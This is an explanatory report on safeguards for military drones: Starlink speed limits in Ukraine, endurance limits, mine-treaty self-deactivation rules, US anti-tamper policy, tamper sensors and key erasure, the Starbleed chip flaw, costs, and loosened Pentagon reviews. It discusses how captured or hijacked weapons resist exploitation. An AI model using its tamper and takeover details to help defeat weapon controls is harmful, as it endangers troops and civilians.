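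A speed limit blocks any terminal that moves too fast, whoever owns it, so it also stopped Ukrainians from using ordinary Starlink on fast drones. The whitelist distinguishes between owners, but only if registration is reliable. Ukraine required anyone with several terminals to register in person, so that collaborators could not register terminals remotely for the Russians. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) judged that the block was already reducing Russia's ability to attack Ukrainian supply lines.

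The restrictions reached the Ukrainian military's own satellite service on the night of 13–14 October, when Starshield, a version of Starlink that SpaceX provides under US government contracts, began to cut out above about 160 km/h. The Ukrainian communications specialist Serhii Beskrestnov said his country's forces had received no warning and that the limit disrupted a number of missions, according to The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026). *Starlink limit hits Ukraine’s drones. The battlefield depends on SpaceX* (Marszałkowski, 2026) cites unconfirmed reports that some operators lost contact at only 60–70 km/h.

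Starlink's speed limit was lifted on 24 October but was back by mid-November. TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026) reports that by the end of November it applied only over Russian-occupied territory. Ukraine cannot lift the limit itself. Musk says Washington sets it, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio says the decision is Musk's. Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on* reports that Musk ordered the October limit amid tension between the American and Ukrainian presidents.

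The speed cap mostly affects drones that have to fly fast while connected. Attack drones on missions of 50 to 200 kilometres had been flying at about twice the permitted speed. Interceptors that chase jet-powered Russian drones also lost their usual link. The cap barely affected short-range drones that use ordinary radio, or drones striking deep inside Russia, which Ukraine already steers by other means.

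A soldier can remove DJI's limits by reprogramming the drone. SpaceX's limits are harder to remove because the company controls the satellites as well as the terminal, and a soldier cannot make a satellite carry the drone's signals. That control also gives the supplier the power over an army's weapons that worries foreign buyers. Cutting the link has much less effect on an autonomous weapon, which would keep flying without it, so Ukraine's experience gives armies a reason to build drones that do not need the satellites.

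### Endurance and reach

Every drone has a limit that needs no position signal, because it stops flying when its battery or fuel runs out. The distance it can cover, its reach, is its speed multiplied by its flight time:

- 100 km/h for 30 minutes gives 50 kilometres.
- 200 km/h for 24 hours gives 4,800 kilometres.

The second drone can reach 96 times as far as the first, so the area it could threaten is about 9,000 times as large. An intruder who takes over a drone in flight gets only its remaining flight time. After 20 minutes, the first drone, which can fly for 30 minutes, has ten minutes left and can travel about 17 kilometres. These figures assume still air. A 50 km/h tailwind would extend the first drone's reach from 50 kilometres to 75.

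Battery capacity is a physical limit that no radio message can raise during a flight, but an owner can replace the battery on the ground. Russian engineers extended the Molniya-2's range by adding engines and batteries. The Record reports that "1001" lets DJI drones use high-capacity batteries, which suggests that a software setting had been helping to enforce a physical limit. Evaluators should therefore ask how far a weapon could fly with a larger battery or without its payload.

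| Limit | What sets it | Can a remote intruder lift it? | Can someone who holds the weapon lift it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geofence or timer in the flight software | A setting | Yes, by taking over the software | Yes, by replacing the software |
| Independent cut-off | A setting in a separate device | Not from the flight computer, though false signals may mislead it | Yes, by removing the device |
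| Supplier's control of a satellite link | A setting on the supplier's network | Only by breaking into the supplier's systems | No, but they can use another link or none |
| Battery or fuel | A physical quantity | No | Yes, by adding more |

On a data sheet, a software flight timer may look much like a short battery life, since both end the flight after, say, 30 minutes. The table shows why a specification should state which one the designer is relying on.

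### What mine rules add

A drone that has run out of power may still be dangerous, because its warhead can lie on the ground with a working fuze. Governments have already set limits on mines and booby-traps, which can also stay behind after an attack, in Amended Protocol II, a 1996 addition to a treaty on conventional weapons. Its strictest time limits apply to anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance.

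UNMAS's *Amended Protocol II* (1996) requires designers to ensure that no more than 10 percent of activated mines fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up feature that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still functions as a mine after 120 days. If an aircraft scatters 10,000 mines, at most 1,000 may fail to self-destruct on time. If 1,000 do fail, the back-up must disable at least 990 of them, leaving no more than ten that still work after 120 days.

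Under the Protocol's definition, a mine self-deactivates when a component it needs, such as a battery, is irreversibly exhausted. Self-deactivation works well alongside a self-destruct mechanism because the two, like a fuze's safety features, tend to fail in different ways. If the battery dies early, a self-destruct mechanism that needs its power cannot destroy the mine, but the mine cannot detect a victim either.

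The Protocol's rule is weaker for scattered mines aimed at vehicles. It requires them to self-destruct or neutralize themselves only "to the extent feasible" and sets no percentages. Governments could also postpone parts of the rule for up to nine years for mines they already owned. The rule's figures apply to how a mine is designed and built, and proving them takes many tests. To show with 95 percent confidence that no more than one mine in 1,000 survives, testers would have to test about 3,000 mines and find no survivors. Showing at the same confidence that no more than one in ten fails takes only 29 tests without a failure.

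A drone that lands beside a road and waits for a vehicle to set it off might meet the Protocol's definition of a mine, although the Protocol was not written for drones. Its approach would suit drones more generally if designers shortened the periods. A specification could require that no more than ten in 10,000 drones that come down without exploding can still detonate after 24 hours. The fuze's energy would have to drain without a command from the flight computer. The explosive would remain, so people would still have to clear it, and a captor could still reuse it.

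### What short endurance costs

A short flight time reduces how long a drone can wait for a target as well as how far it can go. Waiting time is the total flight time minus the time needed to get there. For the drone that flies at 100 km/h for 30 minutes:

| Distance to target | Time to get there | Time left to wait | Drones needed to watch one spot for 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 12 minutes | 18 minutes | 80 |
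| 40 km | 24 minutes | 6 minutes | 240 |
| 50 km | 30 minutes | None | Impossible |

The last column assumes that no drone returns. A single drone that flew for 24 hours could do almost all of that work. Short-range drones also require launch crews to work closer to the enemy, so limiting range to protect people from a commandeered drone may put the soldiers who operate it in more danger. Armies that want to attack supply lines far behind the front will not accept a 30-minute battery.

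A force that uses long-range drones can limit how far a seized drone could fly by loading only the fuel each mission needs. Suppose a 200 km/h drone with a 24-hour tank has a target 300 kilometres away. The flight takes 90 minutes, and another 30 minutes of fuel allows time to search. The drone's range is then 400 kilometres instead of 4,800, and an intruder who seizes it at the target can fly it at most another 100 kilometres. An intruder who takes control by radio cannot add fuel, and this safeguard needs no extra equipment.

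However, crews will usually want to load extra fuel as a reserve, with good reason. A 50 km/h headwind, for example, would stretch the outward flight to two hours and use up all the search time. An intruder who took control of the drone could use that reserve too. A force can limit it by having the planning software calculate the fuel needed from the forecast and requiring an officer to approve anything above that amount. A soldier could still break the rule and add fuel by hand, but an intruder who reaches the drone only by radio could not add any.

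## Protecting a weapon that has been captured

Someone who captures a drone can read its memory chips and may spend months studying them in a laboratory. Anti-tamper measures make that work slower and more expensive, or leave little for the captor to find. Owners need these measures because a drone can end up in an adversary's hands, as an RQ-170 did in Iran.

### What the United States program protects

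The Department of Defense's Directive 5200.47E, *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), governs anti-tamper work on American weapons. Deputy Secretary Robert Work signed it in September 2015, and the Department last amended it in December 2020. It defines anti-tamper as engineering work to "prevent or delay" the exploitation of "critical program information", which is roughly the software, hardware and other elements that give US forces a technical advantage they would lose if an enemy obtained them. The aim is to hinder enemies from developing countermeasures, acquiring the technology, or altering a system after reverse-engineering it (taking it apart to work out its design).

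Every part of the US Department of Defense must comply with its anti-tamper policy. The policy covers research, urgent purchases, joint programs with allies and all exports, including surplus equipment, whenever the finished item contains critical program information. The Secretary of the Air Force runs the anti-tamper program for the whole Department. The National Security Agency confirms that the protection of a weapon's cryptography matches the required level of anti-tamper.

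Before a weapon is exported, the Air Force and the Under Secretary for Policy check that it meets its anti-tamper requirements. The Pentagon has moved the agency that guards sensitive technology in arms sales from the policy office to the acquisition office. Airforce Technology's *Pentagon consolidate DSCA and DTSA to speed up arms sales, boost industry* warns that the move may reduce outside scrutiny.

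Woods (2023), then the Pentagon's director for anti-tamper, describes the process in *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification Update*. Officials identify the critical information and set a level of protection according to the "consequence of compromise", meaning the military advantage the United States would lose and the time and resources it would need to regain it. Engineers then develop an anti-tamper plan alongside the weapon. Experts review the finished design and report to the program's leaders, who decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Those leaders are also responsible for cost and schedule, which gives them a reason to accept the risk.

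Critical program information does not include some of what a captor most wants. Woods excludes unmodified commercial technology, waypoints, target locations and cryptographic solutions. A drone assembled entirely from commercial parts may therefore contain none, even though it carries the key that authenticates its orders. Separate rules govern keys, and the Directive on autonomous weapons still requires "appropriate" anti-tamper mechanisms. A finding of "no critical program information" does not prove that a drone needs no protection from a captor.

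### Late and uneven use since 1999

The Pentagon first told the military services to use anti-tamper techniques in 1999 and put the Air Force in charge in 2001. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, then collected information from 17 weapon programs for its report *Defense Acquisitions* (2004).

Program managers disagreed about what needed protection. One listed 400 critical technologies, and an intelligence agency cut the list to about 50. Another treated an entire system as a single critical technology, and the agency divided it into about 15. In one case, two military services used the same technology but only one protected it, so an enemy could have learned its secrets from the other service's weapon.

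Many programs also started work on protection too late. One team applied a protective coating without consulting the engineers working on the rest of the system, and found just before production that it caused malfunctions. Another program's generic coating also caused malfunctions, and when the program asked a national laboratory for help, the laboratory's solution melted key components. A third program needed a technique that was still in development, so it relied on American personnel to keep the equipment in a locked room when it was abroad, which would not work for a drone that flies over enemy territory.

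*Defense Acquisitions* (2008), a follow-up report by GAO, found that the Department still had no formal directive or instruction for carrying out the policy. The Army counted only state-of-the-art technologies as critical program information, while the Navy counted software and put hardware in a separate category. The Navy was building a shared database of critical information, but the Air Force and the Missile Defense Agency were not contributing to it. Of the five programs that had experience choosing protections, four had struggled to tell how much protection was enough.

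The Department issued an instruction in July 2008, and GAO closed three of its five recommendations from 2004 as implemented. It closed the other two as not implemented, including one to keep checking how well generic techniques worked. GAO also closed both recommendations from 2008 as implemented, although one depended on a manual that the Department was still writing and expected to finish in October 2013.

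The confusion over definitions lasted much longer. In October 2023 Woods reported that more than 100 Pentagon documents used the term "critical program information" and defined it in several conflicting ways, and he proposed a single definition. In late August 2026 the Department of Defense's official list still showed the October 2020 version of the instruction that defines the term, *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification and Protection* (2015), as current.

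These reviews are better evidence of how the program was managed than of how strong the protections are. In 2008 the auditors did not judge whether any weapon's protection was sufficient, and no later public audit appears to have done so. GAO's web page *Ensuring the Effective Protection of Technologies Critical to U.S. National Security Interests*, archived in December 2020, still called for better coordination and for ways to measure the program's effectiveness.

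### Hiding, barriers, detection and response

Designers usually combine several layers of protection. They encrypt a drone's software so that a captor who copies the memory chip gets only scrambled data. But the processor has to decrypt the software to run it, and a captor may be able to read anything that travels between chips on the circuit board. Designers therefore try to keep the decryption key and the decrypted program inside a single chip.

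Physical barriers can protect a chip inside a captured weapon. GAO's example is a thin opaque coating that makes a component difficult to remove or dissect without badly damaging it. The coating also hides the circuits underneath. However, a captor with enough samples can ruin several while learning how to open one.

Sensors can detect an attack while the barrier is delaying it. A switch can detect when the casing is opened, and a mesh of fine wires around a chip can detect a cut. Other sensors detect abnormal temperatures or voltages, which an attacker may use to disrupt a chip's own checks.

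Once the sensors detect an attack, the device can erase its secrets. Overwriting a four-gigabyte target-recognition model at 100 megabytes a second takes 40 seconds, and a drone with a broken battery may lose power before then. If the drone stores the model encrypted, it only has to erase the 32-byte key, which takes a tiny fraction of a second and leaves the model unreadable.

If a drone erases its flight records to keep them from a captor, investigators who recover it cannot tell whether it malfunctioned or somebody took it over. The drone can instead encrypt the records with its owner's public key, so that only the owner, who holds the private key, can read them.

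Whoever captures a drone can't extract secrets it never carried, such as the private key used to sign its orders or, if each drone has its own key, the other drones' keys.

### Power, false alarms and repair

Sensors that respond to an attack need power even when the drone is switched off in a crate. A small one-ampere-hour battery can run a sensor that draws 20 microamperes for about 5.7 years, or one that draws 200 microamperes for about seven months. Cold and ageing shorten both times.

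Designers also have to decide what happens when that battery runs down. If the key is in permanent memory, a captor can wait until the sensors stop working and then open the device. If the key is in memory that needs power, it is lost when the battery runs down. This is safer against a captor, but drones left in a depot for too long cannot verify orders until technicians reload their keys.

Sensitive tamper detectors can cause false alarms. Suppose 10,000 drones each have a one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm every month, perhaps from a hard knock in a truck. About ten will trigger in a month, and about 580 will have triggered at least once after five years. If the response only erases keys, a workshop can reload them. If it burns out the circuits, the army will have destroyed about 580 of its own drones. A saboteur who learns what sets the sensors off could also disable every drone in a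 depot, a common-cause failure.

A drone can reduce this problem by changing its response after launch. In storage, it might only record that someone opened the casing and refuse to fly until a technician has inspected it. In flight, it might treat a crash, or a landing that nobody ordered, as a capture and erase its keys at once. If it crashed among friendly troops, they only have to reload the keys. The trigger should not depend on satellite position, or an enemy could make drones erase their keys by sending false navigation signals.

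Repair is simplest when the protected parts sit in one small sealed module. A mechanic can then replace a motor or a battery without disturbing the tamper sensors, and swap the whole module if it fails. Otherwise, mechanics need a way to switch the sensors off, and an enemy who steals that access can do the same. Sealed modules and sensors also add to the price of each drone, which matters most for drones built to be cheap enough to lose.

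### How evaluators grade resistance

The detailed American anti-tamper guidelines are classified, but civilian standards show how grading can work. FIPS 140-3, the federal standard for cryptographic modules, has four levels of physical security:

| Level | Main physical protection | Value once an enemy holds the drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts | Almost none |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show signs of tampering | Little, because the owner never sees the broken seal |
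| 3 | Strong enclosure; opening a cover erases the keys | Useful if the sensors have power |
| 4 | Sensors detect penetration from any side, and the module also resists abnormal temperatures and voltages | Strongest |

Level 2 is more useful against tampering in the owner's own depot, where an inspector can notice a broken seal before the drone flies.

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, comes with a method that scores an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, equipment and access it requires. Suppose an expert needs three weeks and specialized equipment, but no confidential knowledge, to extract a key. That scores four points for time, six for expertise and four for equipment, a total of 14. If the expert also has to reach the device secretly in a guarded depot, the difficult access adds ten points, for a total of 24, and the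 attack requires "high" potential. An enemy who has collected a dozen crashed drones has unlimited access, which adds no points, so the same attack requires only "moderate" potential. A grade earned under one assumption about access may therefore be misleading under another.

Time also needs to be measured against how long the secret stays useful:

| Secret in the drone | When it stops being useful to a captor |
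|---|---|
| Temporary key for one flight | When the flight ends |
| Drone's own long-term key | When the owner deletes it from the ground stations |
| Key that the whole fleet shares | When the owner has replaced it on every drone |
| Target-recognition software | When the owner has changed it substantially, perhaps years later |

Three weeks of resistance is more than enough to protect the first secret, enough for the second if the owner notices the loss, and far too little for the last. The first successful attack is usually the slowest because the attacker has to find a method. Breaking into a second drone of the same type may take only hours, so a test report should give both times.

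### Starbleed

A barrier that appears sound may still fail because of a mistake inside the chip. In 2020, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute in Germany described Starbleed, a flaw in several families of programmable chips, known as FPGAs, made by the American company Xilinx. FPGAs are common in military electronics because engineers can configure them after they leave the factory. The configuration file may contain valuable designs, so Xilinx let customers encrypt it and built the decryption circuit into the chip.

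The researchers could read the encrypted file without breaking the cipher or extracting the key. They altered it so that the chip itself decrypted the contents and left them where an outsider could read them. The file also contained the secret that the chip used to check whether a configuration was genuine, so someone who had decrypted the file could replace the design as well as copy it.

The mistake was difficult to repair because it was in the circuit, which no software update could change. Owners could replace the chip with a newer type, but that often means redesigning and retesting the circuit board. Otherwise they could only make it harder to reach the connections used for loading configurations, which helps while they have the equipment but much less after it is captured.

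The attack took place in a laboratory, and the public record does not show that anyone has used it on a weapon. It still matters because weapons may stay in service for decades. A specification can account for such flaws by requiring that no single chip protect the whole fleet's secrets and that technicians be able to replace the security module without rebuilding the drone.

### Protection and wreckage in Ukraine

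Ukraine and Russia lose so many drones that each has to assume the other will study them. Evidence about how they protect the electronics is weak because it comes mostly from one side's claims. The best-supported success may be the Hornet drone. Russian troops who captured one reportedly failed to obtain its AI software, but it is unclear whether encryption, erasure or crash damage prevented them.

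In the spring of 2025, Russian social media posts described Ukrainian drones carrying malicious code. According to the posts, the code damaged the reprogramming port, blocked new software or revealed the position of whoever flew the drone next. These claims are hard to verify, and Ukraine gains from them even if they are exaggerated, because they make captors more cautious. A workshop can get around such code by replacing the flight computer.

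Explosives are a cruder form of protection. Ukrainian authorities have warned that fallen Russian drones may carry charges that explode when handled. A charge can protect the contents of a circuit board by destroying it on impact, but a charge triggered by opening the casing targets the finder, who may be a child. Amended Protocol II, a treaty that limits mines, also forbids booby-traps made to look like harmless portable objects and restricts other booby-traps in populated areas. Erasing keys electronically protects the secrets without endangering the finder.

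Ukraine has learned a great deal about Russian supply chains from wreckage. The Royal United Services Institute, a British research group, reported in 2022 that 27 Russian weapon systems contained at least 450 kinds of foreign-made components. Ukrainian military intelligence publishes lists of such parts. In June 2025 it described a Russian drone, the V2U, that it said could find and select targets by itself using a commercially available computer module. Ukraine thus learned about a new capability and which supplier to press for tighter controls.

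Russia's most visible gain from captured drones has been working aircraft. Whoever finds a drone can also learn which radio frequencies it uses, but an enemy can often learn those by listening to its signals in flight, so hiding them inside the casing has limited value.

### Secrecy and control

Anti-tamper measures may prevent an enemy from copying a captured drone's targeting software or extracting the key that authenticates its orders. But they do not stop the enemy from rebuilding the drone for its own use, as Russian workshops have done with captured Vampire bombers.

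Anti-tamper measures also help keep a drone under its commander's control. A drone that verifies signed orders checks the signatures against public keys stored in its arming chip. If a corrupt maintenance worker could replace those keys, the drone would accept the worker's orders and reject the commander's. Sensors and barriers around the chip make the keys harder to replace, which fits the part of the anti-tamper definition that covers altering a system.

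Tamper protections do not help when an order arrives correctly signed, for instance from a ground station that the enemy has overrun while its operator was still logged in. Nobody has touched the drone, so its tamper sensors do not trigger.

A specification should state separately how long a captured drone must resist its captor and how quickly its owner must be able to cancel a stolen ground station's authority. Testers can check the second requirement by taking a working ground station with its operator logged in and measuring how long the drones continue to obey it.

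## What the safeguards cost and which are dropped under pressure

Most safeguards add to a weapon's price, including the sealed modules, sensors and separate chips that protect a captured drone. A $50 chip hardly matters on a million-dollar missile, but on a drone that an army expects to lose on its first flight, it takes money that could go to the battery or camera.

Drone Dominance, a Pentagon program to buy small attack drones that fly into their targets, is a useful source of public prices. Companies bring drones to a competition called a Gauntlet, where soldiers fly them on test missions, and the highest-scoring companies win orders. The program plans four main rounds and aims to buy more than 200,000 drones by 2027.

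### What a chip costs in drones

A billion dollars buys 200,000 drones at $5,000 each, the average price the Pentagon has paid. Adding a $50 secure chip to each drone reduces that to about 198,000. Adding $500 of protection, perhaps a sealed module, tamper sensors and a separate arming chip, reduces it to about 182,000. The $50 and $500 are round numbers for illustration. The Pentagon bought 30,000 drones for about $150 million after the first Gauntlet and 60,000 for $300 million after the second, according to Brest (2026), in *The US Military’s $1 Billion Drone Plan to Take on China*.

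The remaining drones have to be cheaper. The Pentagon expects to buy a total of roughly 300,000 for $1.1 billion, which leaves about $650 million for the last 210,000, or $3,100 each. On that budget, the Pentagon could buy about 3,300 fewer drones if each carried the $50 chip, or about 29,000 fewer with the $500 package, a 14 percent cut in the remaining purchase.

Planners had hoped drone prices would fall more steeply. Small Wars Journal (2025) gave the original target as about $2,300, while the Department of War has since aimed for about $3,000. The further prices stay above the plan, the harder it is to justify a safeguard that adds nothing to a drone's range or accuracy.

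| Price of one drone | Bought with $1 billion | With a $50 chip | With $500 of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 (Ukrainian or Russian attack drone) | 2,500,000 | 2,222,000 | 1,111,000 |
| $3,000 (Pentagon's target) | 333,000 | 328,000 | 286,000 |
| $5,000 (Pentagon's average so far) | 200,000 | 198,000 | 182,000 |
| $130,000 (medium-range strike drone) | 7,692 | 7,689 | 7,663 |

The $400 is the midpoint of the price range that Inside Unmanned Systems' *Beyond the Gauntlet* gives for drones that Ukraine and Russia build. The $130,000 is the price ceiling that the Pentagon reportedly set in November for drones that fly 20 to 600 nautical miles, according to Faisal (2026), in *Pentagon Offers Up to $500 Million for Cheap Long-Range Strike Drones*. At that ceiling, $500 of protection adds less than half a percent to the price of each drone, so price is a weak reason to leave it out.

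A safeguard is worth buying if it saves more drones than the same money would buy. At $5,000 a drone, the $50 chip meets that test if an enemy would otherwise disable or take over more than 1 percent of the fleet, and the $500 package does if the figure is above 9 percent. This calculation understates the value of safeguards because it counts a stolen drone only as a lost one. A stolen drone can also attack its owner's troops, which does far more damage than the loss of the drone.

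The cost per drone of designing and certifying a secure module also depends on how many drones share it. If that work cost $3 million, it would add $50 to each of 60,000 drones. If each of the nine companies that won orders in the second Gauntlet developed its own module, the total for the same 60,000 drones would be $27 million, or $450 each. A common module is much cheaper, but a flaw in it would affect every company's drones.

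Price ceilings add to the pressure. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase II* gives the limits for the second round as $5,500 for a long-range drone and $4,500 for one that fights at close quarters. A company that already charges $5,500 for its long-range drone cannot raise the price to cover $500 of added protection, so it has to accept a smaller profit or spend less on another part.

### Weight, time, training and missed attacks

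Small drones have little weight to spare. In the first Gauntlet's strike mission, each drone carried two kilograms for ten kilometres. A 100-gram security module would use 5 percent of that payload, and NASA's one-pound geofencing device would use more than a fifth. Power use matters less. A one-watt security chip on a drone that draws 500 watts in flight would shorten an 18-minute flight by about two seconds.

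Security testing is slow compared with the program's deadlines. The Pentagon wanted half of the first order within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. The attack team in DARPA's HACMS program, which tested vehicles with verified software, had six weeks with each vehicle. Soldiers flew 23 models in the second Gauntlet (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). At six weeks per model, one attack team would need 138 weeks to test them all, but the rounds are only about 26 weeks apart. One team would need 60 weeks to test only the ten winning entries, so three teams working in parallel could finish before the next round.

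Security tests have not caused the delivery delays so far. By 25 August 2026, more than five months after the first competition, companies had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones then on order. Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, attributes the delay mainly to a shortage of parts that comply with American limits on Chinese components. Those limits are partly a safeguard, and the Pentagon has accepted the delay and the price. According to *Beyond the Gauntlet*, Chinese parts cost a third to a fifth as much as American ones, so a set that costs $150 from Chinese suppliers would cost $450 to $750 from American ones. On those figures, the Pentagon is already paying $300 to $600 more per drone to control its supply chain, about as much as the hypothetical $500 package.

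Soldiers also need time to learn the safeguards. Before the first Gauntlet they had two hours to learn each drone, and before the second they had four days. Loading a separate key into each of 60,000 drones, at two minutes a drone, would take 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person.

A badly designed safeguard can take more time than it needs to. Soldiers testing the Army's new command network had to type long passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Commanders pushed the companies to let soldiers log in once while other checks run in the background. This removes a strong temptation to share passwords or write them down, but it also makes a captured tablet more valuable if its owner is still logged in, so the background checks have to detect that someone else is holding it.

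The largest cost of the safeguards may come from weapons that fail to fire. In the earlier example, where two of three officers must approve an attack, there was a 2.8 percent chance that too few officers could be reached. If every such failure wastes a $5,000 drone, the average loss is about $140 per drone, nearly three times the price of the $50 chip.

The same failure rate stops more attacks as the drones improve. Officials whom Harper quotes say that only 24 percent of drones in the first Gauntlet reached ten kilometres. If 1,000 such drones set out, about 240 arrive, and the rule stops about seven of them. In the second Gauntlet, all 11 models that the testers flew at long distance reached 15 kilometres. If all 1,000 arrive, the rule stops 28. Commanders may therefore come to resent a safeguard they hardly noticed when most drones failed anyway.

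The Pentagon's method of comparing long-range drones reinforces this. Faisal reports that the Pentagon will rank entries by cost per successful strike, including launchers, ground stations and software. For example, a $130,000 drone that succeeds 80 percent of the time costs $162,500 per successful strike. Adding a $500 safeguard raises that figure by 0.4 percent, while a consent rule that lowers the success rate to 78 percent raises it by 2.6 percent. The ranking won't reflect either safeguard's value in preventing a takeover unless the trial includes someone who attempts one.

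### What the Pentagon has loosened since July 2025

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's July 2025 memorandum let colonels authorize small drones and rescinded policies that had restricted drone production and use. It gave units faster access to drones but did not repeal the Directive, which requires appropriate cybersecurity and anti-tamper protection even for weapons that skip senior review.

Some requirements have held or become stricter. The second Gauntlet was the first to exclude Chinese motors and battery packs from its orders. *Gauntlet Phase II* describes warhead rules that still require a safe-and-arm device, a timer that delays arming until the drone is at a safe distance, a visible sign of whether the warhead is armed, and a way to end the mission and make the warhead inert.

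The same article does not mention authenticated orders, signed firmware or anti-tamper measures, although the solicitation may cover them. The published scores do not show how the drones did in the cybersecurity checks behind Blue UAS, the Pentagon's list of approved small drones, so outsiders cannot use the competition to judge whether those checks have weakened or only become faster.

On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a second memorandum, on weapons and sensors that defend against drones. It instructs officials to treat delay as an operational risk, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. Executive Gov, a news site that covers federal contracting, describes several changes:

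- **Software approval.** A single process for the whole department is meant to cut approval of tested systems from months to days or weeks.
- **Safety review.** The services may not repeat a review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk.
- **Legal review.** Lawyers should finish within ten days of receiving the information they need.
- **Interim approval.** If tests point to low or manageable risk, soldiers can use a system while officials complete the longer-term paperwork.
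- **Refusals.** An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force that leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work.

None of these changes removes a safeguard from a weapon or alters the rules on when soldiers may use counter-drone weapons. Faster reviews also have a safety benefit, since a base without defences is exposed while officials deliberate. But many counter-drone weapons that protect bases are exempt from the Directive's senior review, so the reviews that Hegseth has shortened are among the main outside checks on them. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*, US forces in the Middle East received more than 24,000 counter-drone systems in 2026 and about 1,300 one-way attack drones.

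A ban on repeated reviews saves time but removes a second chance to find mistakes. If two teams of reviewers each miss a particular flaw 30 percent of the time, independently of each other, both miss it 9 percent of the time. A compromise would be to let a second service repeat only the parts of a review that matter most, such as tests of who can command the weapon.

The treatment of refusals is more troubling because it makes refusing a weapon harder than approving one. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the corrected version Hegseth issued on 5 November tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". An official who worries about a weak command link has to put the objection in writing. The published accounts don't mention any similar requirement for an official who approves the weapon to record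 what could go wrong.

### Project Agincourt and the planned command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to bring the military's scattered drone work under a new four-star headquarters, Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memorandum of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for sending the president a nominee to lead the command and 1 October 2027 for an initial operating capability. The project's leaders wrote that the secretary could delegate existing powers to the command if Congress did not pass legislation.

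The president can create the command without a new law, according to the National Law Review, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. The Senate's draft defense bill would authorize a similar command with its own budget and the authority to run operational tests.

Putting one commander in charge of both fielding and testing drones could help or harm security. Operators who test drones can report faults directly to the manufacturer. But a commander whose success depends on fielding drones quickly would also oversee the tests that could delay them. The Pentagon has also proposed a deep cut to its independent operational test office. An outside red team that reports to someone other than that commander would keep some of the testing independent.

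Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead the project, wrote in an October letter quoted by MeriTalk that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and that competitions, exercises and combat would decide which ones the Pentagon buys in quantity. Combat is a good test of whether a drone hits its target, but a poor first test of whether someone can take the drone over, because an enemy who finds a way in may save that access for a more important battle.

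### The warning about the Army's command network

Pressure for speed has also affected the software that carries orders. Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the Army's new network connecting soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril, a maker of drones and battlefield software, won a $100 million contract to build the prototype with partners including the data company Palantir. Anduril said the prototype was working in a battlefield test eight weeks after the award.

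On 5 September 2025 an Army technology official, Gabriele Chiulli, warned in an internal memorandum that the platform had "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance". The wording comes from Pomerleau, in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), which carries a Reuters report, the memorandum described three main problems:

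- Any authorized user could open every application and all data, regardless of clearance or need.
- The system kept no log of what users did.
- It ran applications from other companies that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed examination.

Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an enemy would gain lasting, undetectable access. An intruder in such a network might send weapons false orders with valid codes, and the missing log would make it hard to identify the sender.

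Anduril called the memorandum an "outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the problems as part of normal development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memorandum was part of a process for ranking and reducing weaknesses. These replies don't contradict the warning, since a flaw that was serious in September could have been fixed by October. But only the Army and its contractors have publicly reported the repairs.

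Some later evidence points to improvement. Army officials told Axios in August 2026 that every application now undergoes code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews, and that they had excluded vendors who could not meet the security requirements. During a recent test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and isolated it automatically. Two months later Anduril won a further five-year deal, worth up to $1.8 billion, to extend the network to more units, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*.

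The Army thus built the network first and added basic controls afterwards. That order is tolerable for a prototype at a training ground, provided that nobody connects live weapons to it before the controls work. It also makes the cost of security hard to see. *GAO Offers Recommendations for Army's Battlefield Network Modernization Effort* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in August 2026 GAO found the Army had no estimate of the network's lifetime cost.

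### Ukraine, Russia and China

Ukraine was set to produce five to six million small attack drones in 2026, according to Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*. Putting a $50 chip in five million of them would cost $250 million, the price of 625,000 more drones at $400 each. A country short of ammunition is unlikely to give up that many drones to guard against a danger it has rarely faced. Authentication in software is much cheaper, since a drone's existing processor can check a tag on each order. The main burden is then distributing keys, which is hard for units that lose drones every day.

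Russia and Ukraine both seem to keep or add protections that help them against each other. Ukraine asked SpaceX to block unregistered Starlink terminals even though its own users then had to register theirs, and both sides use fiber-optic drones that jammers cannot disrupt. Russian troops have removed the flight limits from DJI drones, but a foreign company set those limits for civilian pilots, so their removal does not show that Russia would drop a safeguard designed to keep its weapons under its commanders' control.

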